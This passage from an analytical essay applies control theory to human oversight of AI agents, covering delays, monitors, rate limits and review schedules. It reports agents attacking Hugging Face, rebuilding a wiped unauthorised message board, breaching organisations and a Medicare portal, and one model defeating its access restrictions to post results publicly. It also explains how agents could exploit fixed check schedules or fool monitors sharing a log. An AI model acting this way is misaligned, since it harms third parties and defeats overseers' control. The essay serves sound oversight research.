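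Gradual adjustment is possible when growth is slow enough. By Åström's rule, a ten-day delay requires a doubling time of at least 21 days. An authority could therefore keep enough restrictions in place permanently that infections take at least three weeks to double, and adjust the rest using ten-day-old reports.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their skill in computer security attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) covers the attack itself. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, summarise an account of the wider events by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up. According to the panel, no human directed the agents' individual steps. The main dates are as follows:

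| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's engineers see some unauthorised network traffic |
| July | An audit at OpenAI reveals the wider significance of that traffic |
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |

The traffic was first seen in May, 50 to 80 days before 20 July. The engineers noticed something within the first weeks of the activity, and most of the delay came from not understanding it. If they had understood the traffic by the end of May, they would have had six weeks to tighten the agents' restrictions before the attack.

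Hugging Face disclosed the attack within five days of its start. OpenAI could have restrained its agents, but it did not identify them as the likely source until a week after the attack ended, at most nine days after it began.

The volume of material may help explain why understanding took so long. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. At ten seconds per item, a person would need about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to read them all. Software could search them much faster, but someone would first have to know that the board existed.

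METR also found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. If one agent had started it and the others had joined over three days, their number would have doubled every seven or eight hours on average. This rate is hypothetical, because many agents may have started separately, and any growth had to stop at 1,200 agents. A delay of hours or a few days was therefore long enough to matter, and OpenAI's was nine days.

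In one correction, OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new board within days of the evaluations restarting. Wiping the board did not change whatever had led the agents to create it, whereas a lockdown changes the growth itself.

Rosenbacke and colleagues agree with the panel that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people could control more capable systems. The timeline also supports a more specific worry, because the attack was over before OpenAI knew about it. Containment prevented further harm but came too late to limit the attack.

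### Other incidents with AI agents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the company scanned about 141,000 evaluation transcripts and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anadolu Agency reports that the evaluations dated back to April and that Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

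The earliest of these evaluations therefore took place nearly three months or more before anyone recognised the problem. Yet Anthropic's search cannot have taken more than about ten days, because OpenAI did not identify its own agents until 20 July. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records throughout, but the company had no reason to look for it until July.

Detection was also slow when OpenAI's agents accessed a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of the access in August, at least six weeks later. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access and 10 to 40 days after learning of it. Between learning of the access and reporting it, OpenAI could restrict its agents, but the government could not check its own systems for an intrusion it had not heard about.

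Correction worked better in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, where an AI agent proposed malicious code to a software project and the project's human maintainer rejected it. The code could not take effect without the maintainer's approval, so the result depended on the maintainer's judgement rather than speed.

### Noticing, understanding and acting

The table compares the cases by the speed of the deviation and the slowest step. The COVID-19 figures are those assumed in the example above.

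| Case | Speed of the deviation | Loop delay | What ended it | Effect of the correction | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | Doubled every 8.5 seconds | Up to an hour at many sites | The worm ran out of targets | Reduced congestion, not infections | Acting: administrators had not installed the patch |
| Flash crash | Fell 3% in three minutes | Under five minutes from the start of the steep fall | Probably the automatic pause | Probably helped | None: the pause was automatic |
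| Knight Capital | $150 million of unwanted positions a minute | 45 minutes | Knight stopped the orders | First made it worse | Understanding |
| COVID-19 | Doubled every 3 days | 10 days | Strong restrictions | Helped | Noticing |
| Hugging Face attack | Growth rate unknown | 9 days from the start of the attack | The attack ended before OpenAI's response | Helped only afterwards; the wiped message board returned | Understanding |
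| Medicare portal | A single known event | At least 6 weeks before OpenAI knew | Unknown | Too late for the event itself | Noticing |

Only Slammer was clearly too fast for people at every step. Even if an administrator had recognised the worm in its first second, nobody could have arranged a worldwide block within two minutes. The flash crash might also have been too fast, since a person would have had to decide within minutes whether prices were falling for a good reason.

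Knight's staff could have disconnected their system within minutes of the opening, or prevented the losses by reading an e-mail, and OpenAI's engineers had weeks to act. Both groups had relevant information but did not know what it meant, and more frequent measurements would have given them more of the same. Knight's staff needed the authority to stop the system before anyone had explained the fault, and OpenAI needed somebody to find out why the traffic was there.

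Hindsight makes such warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators know which e-mails mattered, but Knight's staff may have received many harmless error messages that looked the same. If an organisation gets 1,000 unexplained alerts a month and each takes an hour to investigate, it needs about six full-time staff to follow them all up. With only two, it must ignore most of the alerts, possibly including its only early warning.

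## The argument that human oversight cannot keep up with fast AI

A common worry about advanced AI is that it will act too fast for people to correct it. In the terms used so far, the argument has four premises:

1. An AI system's departures from what people want can grow or spread at machine speed.
2. Human correction has a delay that nobody can cut below some floor.
3. No feedback loop can hold a deviation that grows fast relative to its delay.
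4. Nothing else holds the deviation in the meantime.

If all four premises are true of a system, human oversight of that system fails. But the growth in premise 1 has to be fast relative to the delay in premise 2, so the argument can be right about one corrector and wrong about another. By Åström's rule, a user who responds within six seconds can robustly hold a deviation that takes at least 13 seconds to double, while a company that needs 11 days to respond can robustly hold only one that takes at least 23 days. The user could therefore easily hold a deviation that doubles every hour, which is far too fast for the company.

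### Bostrom, Critch and Wentworth on speed

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people act so slowly that their criticism of a machine may come too late to matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known modern version in *Superintelligence* (2014). He calls the rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it a takeoff. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries and leave time for new institutions. A fast one would last minutes, hours or days, so people would have little chance to deliberate and might notice nothing unusual until it was too late. He describes the speed of a takeoff as a ratio:

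rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the system does most of this work itself, optimisation power rises with its ability, so its ability grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant. If recalcitrance rises as fast as optimisation power, the system's ability grows only at a steady rate.

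Bostrom's ratio describes growth in ability, whereas premise 1 is about growth in deviation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) discusses the link between the two. It defines a "capability-control gap" between what AI systems can do and the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand and interrupt them. It points out that a widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate, because the safeguards may have a margin to spare. A constant gap may already be unsafe.

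In *slow motion videos as ai risk intuition pumps*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch illustrates the difference in speed with a slow-motion video in which the passers-by hardly seem to move. He asks viewers to imagine AI systems deciding and acting 10 million times faster than humans for a year. At that ratio, a human who took one second to react would give the AI the equivalent of nearly four months. Critch tried the argument on about 30 people, half of them with the video, and found that those who watched it spent longer working out for themselves what could go wrong. He accepts that speed is neither necessary nor sufficient for a disaster.

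The factor of 10 million compares a transistor, which can switch about a billion times a second, with a brain cell, which can switch about a hundred times. It does not measure how fast a whole AI system works. Current models write about eleven times as fast as people read. Some readers of Critch's post thought a factor of 100 more plausible, and one calculated from the camera's frame rate that the video slows time only about 26-fold. Even at a factor of 100, an AI would do 33 days of work while its supervisor slept for eight hours.

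Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that humanity probably survives if this process works for AI, so safety research should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't. Fast takeoff is one of these cases, because the design would have to be right the first time. But Wentworth does not consider it among the most robust ways for the process to fail, and he spends most of the essay on problems that people don't see.

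One of his examples is leaded petrol. It made engines run more smoothly, and its harm appeared only after decades of large-scale use, so no laboratory test would have revealed it. A slow harm like this can have the same growth-delay product as a fast one if it goes unnoticed for long enough. A harm that grows by 2% a year and goes unnoticed for 50 years has a product of 1, the same as a computer worm that doubles every 8.5 seconds when the defence takes 12 seconds to respond. An overseer who watches only for fast harms may therefore miss slow ones.

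### Whether mistakes multiply

An agent can work very fast and still do nothing but harmless repetition. For its mistakes to grow by themselves, each one has to cause others. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, describe this with a branching ratio, the average number of further harmful events that one harmful event triggers directly. The two work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. In the simplest case, where all mistakes are of one kind, the ratio has the following effects:

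| Branching ratio | What follows from one mistake, on average |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 mistakes in total |
| 0.9 | 10 mistakes in total |
| 1.1 | New mistakes double every 7.3 rounds |
| 2 | New mistakes double every round |

If each mistake leads to fewer than one new mistake on average, chains of mistakes die out, however fast the agents work. If it leads to more than one, the growth rate depends on how long each round takes. Suppose each mistake leads to an average of 1.1 new ones. If agents pass mistakes directly to one another and each round takes 80 seconds, new mistakes double about every ten minutes. If each round has to wait for a person to read a report the next day, they double about once a week.

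The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar point about society as a whole. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the outside world limits how quickly AI can have effects, because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and many applications can improve only through experience in real use. They therefore expect AI to change the world over decades, with people keeping control of it.

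Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment that fits this view. Anthropic put its Claude model in charge of a small office shop for a month. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked, so the shop lost money. An improved version later lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a games console. The model could have made thousands of decisions a day, but the pace of customers' purchases and of restocking limited how fast it could lose money.

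Some of Critch's readers also raised physical limits. An AI that thinks 100 times faster cannot make a drone fly 100 times faster, since that would take about 10,000 times the energy, and an AI that needs people's help has to wait for them to reply. Other readers answered that an AI could talk to thousands of people at once, and that systems which avoid waiting for people would have a competitive advantage. If so, organisations will tend to remove the slowest step from each process, which is usually the one done by a person.

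Slow adoption limits how quickly AI can have effects only until the systems are installed and connected. Companies had installed Microsoft's database software at their own pace, but the Slammer worm spread through it within minutes. A mistake that AI agents copy from one another can spread in the same way through connections that took years to build.

Copies of one model can also fail together without one agent's mistake causing another's. Suppose each of 30,000 agents has a one-in-1,000 chance of making a certain mistake on any given day. If the chances are independent, about 30 agents make it each day. If they all depend on the same trigger, such as a faulty update, no agent makes it on most days, but about once in three years all 30,000 make it at once. The long-run average is the same in both cases. Nagaraj and Lee show that this shared risk does not shrink as the number of agents grows.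 The people correcting the agents see a sudden jump in mistakes, so they may fail to prevent the harm.

Premise 1 is therefore plausible for software agents that work directly with one another, but weak for tasks that pass through people or physical goods. Nobody has published a measured branching ratio for AI agents' mistakes, so how often those mistakes multiply is unknown.

### Systems that help to correct themselves

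The AI researcher Paul Christiano raises the possibility that deviations might shrink without human action. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he considers an AI that wants to help its overseers stay in control. It would keep them informed, avoid deceiving them and let them correct it. Even if it were slightly wrong about what they want, it should recognise that they would want to fix the error, and help them do so. Christiano concludes that a sufficiently corrigible system would become more corrigible over time. He calls this a broad basin of attraction, like a valley where a ball rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes.

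If he is right, the delay matters much less. Suppose an agent makes six new mistakes an hour and finds and fixes half of its outstanding mistakes each hour. The number outstanding settles at about nine, whether its overseers respond in a minute or a month. Overseers who respond late could still cause swings by correcting too strongly, but they could avoid this by not intervening.

A basin has an edge, however. Christiano gives no equation, but a simple one with this property is

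dx/dt = −c · x · (1 − x/b)

Here x is how far the system is from being fully corrigible, c is the rate at which small deviations shrink, and b is the distance to the edge of the basin. A deviation that starts at half of b dies away, while one that starts at 1.1 times b grows faster and faster. The overseers then have to make sure, without knowing where the edge is, that the system starts inside the basin and that no later change, such as retraining or an upgrade to a much more powerful version, pushes it out.

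*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, asks whether developers could start with a fairly powerful AI that behaves corrigibly in situations like those in its training and carefully improve it until it is corrigible everywhere. Its author proposed CAST, a plan for building corrigible AI, and so is sympathetic to the idea, but still believes that trying to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail.

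Evidence on whether current agents correct themselves is mixed. Coding agents often repair their own errors when a test fails, and they ask for clarification on complex tasks. But OpenAI's agents rebuilt their unauthorised message board after the company wiped it. Self-correction may therefore work well for what the agent treats as a mistake, such as code that fails a test, but not at all for behaviour that helps it complete a task. Premise 1 is most worrying for this second kind of behaviour.

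### What waiting for approval costs

The floor on delay in premise 2 is hardest to lower for a single person's reactions, because a pilot cannot train away the time that nerves and muscles need. Most of an institution's delay comes from its own rules, which it can change. Knight Capital, for example, could have let its technicians disconnect the faulty system immediately. Some delay would always remain, because people need time to read and think.

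Approval in advance avoids the floor by making the system wait, and how much this slows the system depends on how many actions need approval. The agent in the earlier example slowed from 720 actions an hour to about 55 when it needed approval for each one. If it needs approval only for irreversible actions, and these are 0.8% of the total, as Anthropic estimated for its customers' agents, it completes about 657 an hour. This requires a way to recognise irreversible actions beforehand.

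Even if people review only irreversible decisions, a large number of agents can create a lot of work. If 30,000 agents each make one decision every 80 seconds and 0.8% of the decisions are irreversible, about three approval requests arrive every second. At a minute per request, the reviews would keep 180 people busy around the clock, which would take more than 750 full-time staff. The reviewers would also be prone to fatigue, which makes approvals less reliable.

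For some tasks, waiting for human approval is itself harmful. If an agent defending a network against a worm like Slammer waits a minute for permission to block it, the number of infected machines doubles seven times. Careful companies that wait for approval may also lose business to rivals that do not.

The effect of an approval step also depends on whether it delays the overseer or the agent. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a human review before the controller steps in adds to the controller's reaction delay, and the agent keeps acting in the meantime. Requiring a manager's signature before anyone can pause an agent therefore slows oversight, whereas the agent is the one slowed if it needs a signature to make a payment.

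### What carries over from linear control

The exact limits behind premise 3 come from linear equations with a single measured deviation. An AI system's behaviour is neither linear nor easy to measure, so control theory may not support the premise at all.

Part of the argument does not depend on the equations. With any system and any rule for correcting it, harm builds up until the first correction takes effect, and that correction is based on an earlier state of the system.

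The thresholds of 0.33, 1 and 2 for the growth-delay product do not carry over so easily. One reason is that AI behaviour can go wrong in several ways at once, and correcting one can worsen another. Suppose one team reduces a chatbot's mistaken refusals and another reduces its harmful answers. Each follows the shower equation with a gain k and a delay τ, but every correction by one team undoes half as much of the other's work. If x is the excess of refusals and y the excess of harmful answers, then

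dx/dt = −k · x(t − τ) + 0.5k · y(t − τ)

dy/dt = −k · y(t − τ) + 0.5k · x(t − τ)

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the difference x − y behaves like a single shower with a gain of 1.5k. A loop is stable if kτ is below about 1.57. If kτ is 1.2, each team's loop would be stable alone, and neither team would find anything wrong with its own. Together the loops have an effective value of 1.8, so the chatbot swings further and further between too strict and too lax.

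AI deviations are also bounded, which can help the overseers. A mistake that doubles every hour cannot corrupt more records than the database contains. If the database contains 800 records and the organisation can tolerate 1,000 bad ones, the growth rate doesn't matter. But a bound above the tolerance still allows unacceptable damage. The Slammer worm stopped spreading only because it had infected nearly every machine it could. Growth also slows as a deviation nears its bound, so investigators who measure it late will underestimate its initial growth rate.

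Measurement causes the most trouble. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of a coding agent whose monitors count destructive operations but do not record what the operations affect. If the agent switches from deleting files in a scratch copy to deleting the same number from the main version of a product, the count stays the same, and adding more monitors of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

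Even when monitors can detect a problem, they may share the same errors. If each monitor's error has variance σ² and any two errors have a correlation r, the average of N monitors has an error variance of

σ² · (r + (1 − r)/N)

With a correlation of 0.5, five monitors reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of monitors can reduce it by more than 50%. Nagaraj and Lee warn that a fifth monitor reading the same log as the other four adds almost nothing, because falsifying that log would mislead all five.

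Correction can also hide an agent's misbehaviour. If a controller keeps suppressing the effects, the results look normal while the agent keeps trying to misbehave. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend monitoring what an agent attempts, such as a draft order, before any safeguard blocks it.

Wentworth describes a worse version of this problem. In his example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the software fail silently, and the customers are no better off. He argues that training AI on human approval has the same effect, because it removes the faults that people notice and favours those they overlook. He gives no measurements to support this, and human feedback clearly does fix some faults. To the extent that he is right, each round of correction makes the next measurement less reliable. The linear equations leave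 this effect out because they assume that the quality of measurements stays constant.

So the limits from linear control theory can be wrong in either direction. Oversight is easier than the theory predicts when growth is bounded or people can stop the system decisively, and harder when faults interact or measurements are misleading. A growth-delay product of 0.8 is little help in judging whether an institution can control an AI system. A product of 7 is more informative because it means about ten doublings during the delay, which multiply a deviation by about a thousand in any system where it can grow that much.

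### A formal version

Nagaraj and Lee model the speed argument mathematically. They represent an agent's risk as a small set of numbers, such as a trading agent's borrowing and its exposure to losses, each with a limit. These numbers normally fluctuate around safe values. The agent may switch to a violating state at a moment nobody can observe directly, for example because someone has tampered with its instructions. Its risk then drifts towards a limit. Monitors take noisy readings at intervals and raise an alarm when the evidence is strong enough.

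If the readings are h apart, the average time before the alarm is

detection delay = h · (1/2 + ln(1/α)/I)

The half is there because the violation starts, on average, midway between two readings. I is the evidence that each reading provides, and α is the tolerated level of false alarms. The reaction delay is the further time between the decision to act and its effect. If M is the distance to the limit and v the speed of the drift, the agent reaches the limit after an escape time of M/v. The loop can work only if

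detection delay + reaction delay < escape time

In the paper's example, a trading agent's monitor takes a reading every 0.1 seconds, I is 0.2 and α is one in 1,000. The monitor needs about 35 readings, or 3.5 seconds, to detect a violation, and the reaction adds 0.05 seconds. The agent would take 20 seconds to reach its limit, so the correction comes in time. With a reading every 30 seconds, it would come too late. The formula shows that even one reading a second is too slow, because 35 readings would take 35 seconds. The longest interval that works is about 0.57 seconds. Tolerating ten times as many false alarms would cut the detection delay by about a third.

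Nagaraj and Lee call this inequality a "Nyquist condition", after the rule that following a variation requires more than two readings per cycle. The analogy is loose, since the inequality compares a delay with the time left before a limit. The inequality is another form of the earlier limit for steady drift, M/τ, but the model adds an account of how the delay depends on the quality of the evidence. The model does not include deviations that compound while the agent is drifting, so it supports a simpler claim than premise 3, that steady drift is enough to defeat a slow corrector.

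Random fluctuations make the condition less safe than it looks. Suppose the trading agent's risk also varies at random, typically by 0.2 in one second, when the distance to the limit is 2. Nagaraj and Lee's formula then gives the chance that the agent passes its limit before the correction takes effect:

| Total delay | Share of the escape time | Chance of passing the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3.55 seconds | 18% | About 0.001% |
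| 10 seconds | 50% | 8% |
| 15 seconds | 75% | 33% |
| 20 seconds | 100% | 59% |

A loop that is only slightly faster than the drift therefore fails often. In the model, some violations are also too brief to catch. If an agent misbehaves for two seconds at a time and detection takes 3.5 seconds, it may do its damage and return to normal before the alarm.

### Review schedules

Nagaraj and Lee also compare ways of timing the checks. Suppose five auditors each examine an agent once every five days. The total number of checks is the same whether they come together or on different days, so the evidence builds up at the same average rate. The longest period without a check is very different:

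| Schedule | Longest gap |
|---|---|
| All five check on the same day | 5 days |
| One checks each day, at a fixed time | 1 day |
| One checks each day, at a random time | At most 2 days |
| Each checks at random, on average every five days | About 6 days in a typical year |

Checks at fixed times give the shortest gap, but an agent or attacker who knows the schedule can act just after a check. Checks at completely random times are unpredictable but occasionally leave a long gap. Nagaraj and Lee recommend one check at a random time within each regular period, the same compromise suggested earlier for a weekly reviewer. Better timing does not help catch problems that all the auditors overlook.

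This advice assumes that someone checks every few days. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act relies on intermittent oversight and assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. An agent that adapts during long tasks can change between inspections, so regulators may lack the means to step in when they need to.

### Irreversible actions

Nagaraj and Lee's strongest claim concerns actions that nobody can undo, such as a completed payment or a deleted production database. They treat such an event as a sudden jump that occurs at a rate Λ. Over a period T, its probability is

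1 − e^(−ΛT)

If the rate is one a day, the probability is 4% over an hour and 63% over a day. The paper proves that these probabilities are the same under every runtime policy, meaning every way of watching an agent and responding while it runs, so more monitors, faster reactions or better schedules make no difference. The only way to lower the risk is to make the action unavailable to the agent beforehand.

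Nagaraj and Lee's proof is short because they assume that nothing done at runtime affects either the rate Λ or the agent's switches between normal and violating states. This implies that runtime policies cannot change the probability. They acknowledge that the result is a corollary of the assumption, which they defend by pointing out that a controller cannot respond to an instantaneous event before it happens.

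That defence covers only responses to the irreversible action itself, not responses to earlier signs of trouble. Suppose an agent under an attacker's influence makes an average of one irreversible mistake a day, and the influence lasts three days if nobody steps in. The probability of at least one such mistake is 95%. If a monitor notices other suspicious behaviour and shuts the agent down within an hour, the probability falls to 4%. The assumption rules out this kind of success. Real incidents have had early signs, such as Knight's unread e-mails and the network traffic before the attack on Hugging Face.

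The result also depends on what counts as a runtime policy. Nagaraj and Lee accept that if an action takes time to become final, people can stop it before then. But they classify a compulsory waiting period or confirmation step as prevention, because it changes what the agent can do. By their definition, a person who approves every payment in advance is part of the prevention. The result therefore applies to people who watch and respond, not to those who approve actions in advance, and only when the irreversible action is the first sign that anything is wrong.

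Nagaraj and Lee's simulations do not test the assumption. They drew the times of the irreversible events independently of the monitors, so the simulated probability could not depend on what the monitors did. Nagaraj and Lee describe all their parameters as illustrative and the model as a "deliberate caricature" of real agents. They have not measured the drift rate, the escape time or Λ for any deployed system, and they call doing so the central open problem. The worked numbers show how the quantities are related, but an operator cannot use them to determine whether a particular agent is safe.

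The practical advice still holds despite these objections. Trading firms already block oversized orders before they reach the market, because they cannot rely on cancelling them afterwards. A limit like this works at any speed without anyone watching it. Premise 4 is false for any harm that such a limit blocks, and the speed argument applies only to harms that no such limit, automatic monitor or enforced pause would stop.

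## Faster automatic loops, slower systems and preset stops

An organisation whose corrections come too late can let a machine make the first correction, slow down the controlled system, or decide in advance when the system must stop. Each option shortens the delay relative to the system's speed, but gives people a new task, such as checking the machine or deciding when to restart the system.

### Cascade control

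A shower with a thermostatic valve is much easier to use than one with ordinary taps. The valve measures the temperature where hot and cold water mix, so it can adjust the mixture almost at once when a neighbour runs a bath. The valve is a fast inner loop that holds the water at a target temperature, and the bather is a slow outer loop that sets the target with a dial. Engineers call this arrangement cascade control.

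A common industrial example is a chemical reactor surrounded by a jacket of cooling water. The inner loop keeps the jacket at a target temperature by adjusting the coolant valve, and the outer loop changes that target when the reactor gets too hot or too cold. If the coolant supply warms up, the inner loop responds before the reactor's temperature has changed much.

Cascade control is especially useful against deviations that grow on their own. By Åström's rule, people who take eight hours to correct a problem can robustly control only a deviation that takes about 17 hours or more to double. An automatic loop with a ten-second delay can control one that doubles every 21 seconds. While the loop works, people only have to correct the errors it leaves.

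Engineers usually make the inner loop three to ten times as fast as the outer one. The inner loop takes time to respond to each new target, which adds lag to the outer loop. If the inner loop behaves like a simple lag and is n times as fast, it adds arctan(1/n) of phase lag at the outer loop's crossover frequency. The added lag is 6 degrees when n is 10 and 18 degrees when n is 3. If both loops are equally fast, the added lag is 45 degrees, which would reduce a comfortable phase margin of 60 degrees to 15.

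AI software reacts much faster than people, but this separation also requires it to adopt a new target much faster than people change the target. If developers need two weeks to retrain an automatic monitor after a policy change, managers who change the policy every two weeks will always be judging a monitor that follows the previous policy.

Layered control systems are still limited by delay. *Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm* describes an arm with layered loops that coped with noise and delays, and adapted without learning when the experimenters blocked its wrist. But when it followed a moving target, its movements became smaller as the target moved faster. In *Sensorimotor delays constrain robust locomotion in a 3D kinematic model*, a simulated fruit fly with three layers of control kept walking after unexpected disturbances, but became less robust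 once its delays exceeded those of real flies.

### Layered steering in people

Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control*, studied how a mountain biker combines a fast loop with a slow one. Reflexes correct for bumps that the rider feels only on hitting them, while the rider uses vision to plan for bends ahead.

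In the first experiment, people used a steering wheel to follow a winding trail on a screen. A motor sometimes jerked the wheel to imitate bumps. Some runs had only bumps, some had only bends, and some had both. The error in the combined runs was roughly the sum of the errors in the other two, which suggests that the two loops worked almost independently. The evidence is moderate. The correlation between the summed and combined errors was 0.57, and they did not differ significantly, but a statistical test can miss a real difference.

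In a second experiment, with four people, the researchers made the steering respond late, made it respond only in coarse steps, or did both. The two impairments again had roughly additive effects, as their model predicts. In the model, the rider's position changes at each time step by the latest disturbance plus the latest correction. If a disturbance can move the rider by at most 1 unit per step, the worst error is at least

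T + 1/(2^R − 1)

T is the delay in steps, and R is the number of bits the loop can carry per step. The first term is the deviation that no corrector with that delay can avoid. The second comes from imprecise information and shrinks quickly as R rises. If the rider sees a disturbance early enough, T is zero.

A nerve of a given thickness can contain a few thick, fast fibres or many thin, slow ones, so the body must trade speed against precision. Nakahira and colleagues show why it can be better to build one loop of each kind. Suppose a fast loop has a delay of 1 step and carries 1 bit per step, while a slow loop has a delay of 5 steps and carries 5 bits per step. Bumps have size 1 and bends have size 10, but the rider sees each bend at least five steps ahead.

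| Loops | Error from bumps | Error from bends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast loops for both | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Slow loops for both | 5.03 | 0.32 | 5.35 |
| Fast loop for bumps, slow loop for bends | 2 | 0.32 | 2.32 |

The eyes work in a similar way. The reflex that steadies them when the head moves has a delay of about 10 milliseconds, compared with about 100 milliseconds for following a moving object by sight. Readers can test the difference by moving a hand from side to side in front of their face. The hand starts to blur at one or two cycles per second, but if they hold it still and shake their head instead, it stays sharp up to about 20 cycles per second.

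Oversight of AI agents can divide the work in the same way, with software responding to sudden faults and people preparing for changes they can foresee, such as a new model release. The errors add this way only if the two kinds of disturbance are independent and small. A bump that throws the rider off the trail also ruins the plan for the next bend. Similarly, a serious incident can force people to change an agent's targets while the monitor is still dealing with the original fault.

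### AI monitors of AI agents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an inner loop for agents that work for hours or days. During limited internal use of such a model, the company saw unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed, so it paused access and built a monitor. The monitor checks the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable separately can lead to a result that nobody would approve. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue.

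Being able to pause a session greatly shortens the delay. In an earlier OpenAI system for internal coding agents, review came within 30 minutes of the end of an interaction. A fault at the start of an hour-long session could go unseen for an hour and a half, and a loop with that delay can robustly control only deviations that take more than three hours to double. The newer monitor can act before the session ends, though OpenAI gives no figure for its reaction time.

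OpenAI tested the monitor by repeating a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged all the misses to be of low severity. In one miss, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on its machine. The command did no harm partly by luck, because it timed out before it ran. The test was also easier than one using new faults, since these faults had prompted the safeguards.

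On 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. The same day, it found that agents in its security evaluations had probably attacked Hugging Face. Both can be true, since the report concerned internal use of a particular model, but a monitor's good record in one setting is weak evidence about agents running elsewhere.

### Correcting the monitor's errors

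A monitor can stop mistakes from multiplying without catching all of them. Suppose each mistake causes two more, and the monitor removes a fraction c of these new mistakes before they spread. Each mistake then leads to an average of 2(1 − c) uncaught ones, so growth stops when c is above one half. If c is 90%, one uncaught mistake leads to an average of 1.25 uncaught mistakes in total, including itself.

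This calculation assumes that the monitor is equally likely to catch any mistake. Suppose instead that it always catches 90% of the types of mistake and never catches the other 10%. Its average catch rate could be the same, and human correctors would face problems less often, but the mistakes it misses would still double every round.

An agent and its monitor are likely to share blind spots if they are versions of the same model. Telukunta and colleagues cite warnings from reviews of large deployments that agents built on a common base model tend to fail together even when they appear independent. Using a different model for the monitor may help, and so may evidence that doesn't pass through the agent, such as customer complaints or a bank's own payment records.

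Other errors develop slowly. A monitor that works well today may miss more faults as developers update the agents and users give them new tasks. If the miss rate doubles every few months, people have time to notice and retrain the monitor, provided they measure the rate often enough. Measuring it is slow when misses are rare. If the monitor misses a serious fault in one session out of 1,000, an auditor has to read about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of finding a miss. At six minutes per session, this takes 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks.

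Ten auditors could finish in less than four days. Repeating known failures, as OpenAI did, is even faster, but it measures only how well the monitor recognises those failures, so an organisation needs both kinds of test.

### Moving and waiting

A person can also avoid oscillation by pausing between corrections. In *Remote Manipulation with Transmission Delay* (1965), the engineer William Ferrell reported experiments in which people operated a remote mechanical arm with delays of up to about three seconds. Without being told to, they made a movement, waited to see its result, and then made the next. This kept the arm under control but took longer. For example, five two-second movements take 10 seconds without a delay, but 25 seconds with a three-second delay after each.

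The same method would end the swings of the chatbot that a team adjusted every month using month-old figures. If the team corrects the whole reported deviation and then skips a month, the deviation goes to zero and stays there, because the next figures the team uses already include the correction.

*Visuomotor adaptation and savings to constant and varying visual feedback delays* reviews earlier simulator studies showing that drivers can learn to steer continuously despite a constant delay. The drivers strayed far from the centre of the lane at first but improved with practice. When the experimenters removed the delay, the drivers did worse than they had before they encountered it, because they were still compensating for it. Delays outside the laboratory also vary, which makes such compensation less reliable than waiting.

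Waiting between corrections does not help if the deviation keeps growing in the meantime. The controlled system has to slow down or wait too.

### Rate limits and checkpoints

A rate limit caps how many actions an agent may take per minute. If a mistake doubles after every n actions and the agents take r actions per minute, the doubling time is n/r minutes. Åström's rule then limits the rate to

r ≤ n/(2.1τ)

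For example, if a mistake doubles every 100 actions and correction takes 10 minutes, the limit is about five actions a minute. Nobody has measured n for real agents, so an operator would have to estimate it from past faults or choose a cautious value. The limit also has to cover all the agents that can pass mistakes to one another, so halving each agent's speed achieves little if the company doubles the number of agents.

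Slowing the agents can also shorten the delay in review. The reviewer in the earlier queue example needed six minutes per request and took an hour on average to answer when nine requests arrived each hour. If the agents work at half the speed, 4.5 requests arrive each hour and the average answer takes 11 minutes. The growth rate halves and the delay falls by a factor of 5.5, so the growth-delay product falls by a factor of 11.

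A checkpoint makes the agent stop after a set time or number of actions until someone has reviewed its work. This might help in cases like one OpenAI incident, in which a long-running model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to submit them publicly. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the software that restricted its access, then submitted its results publicly.

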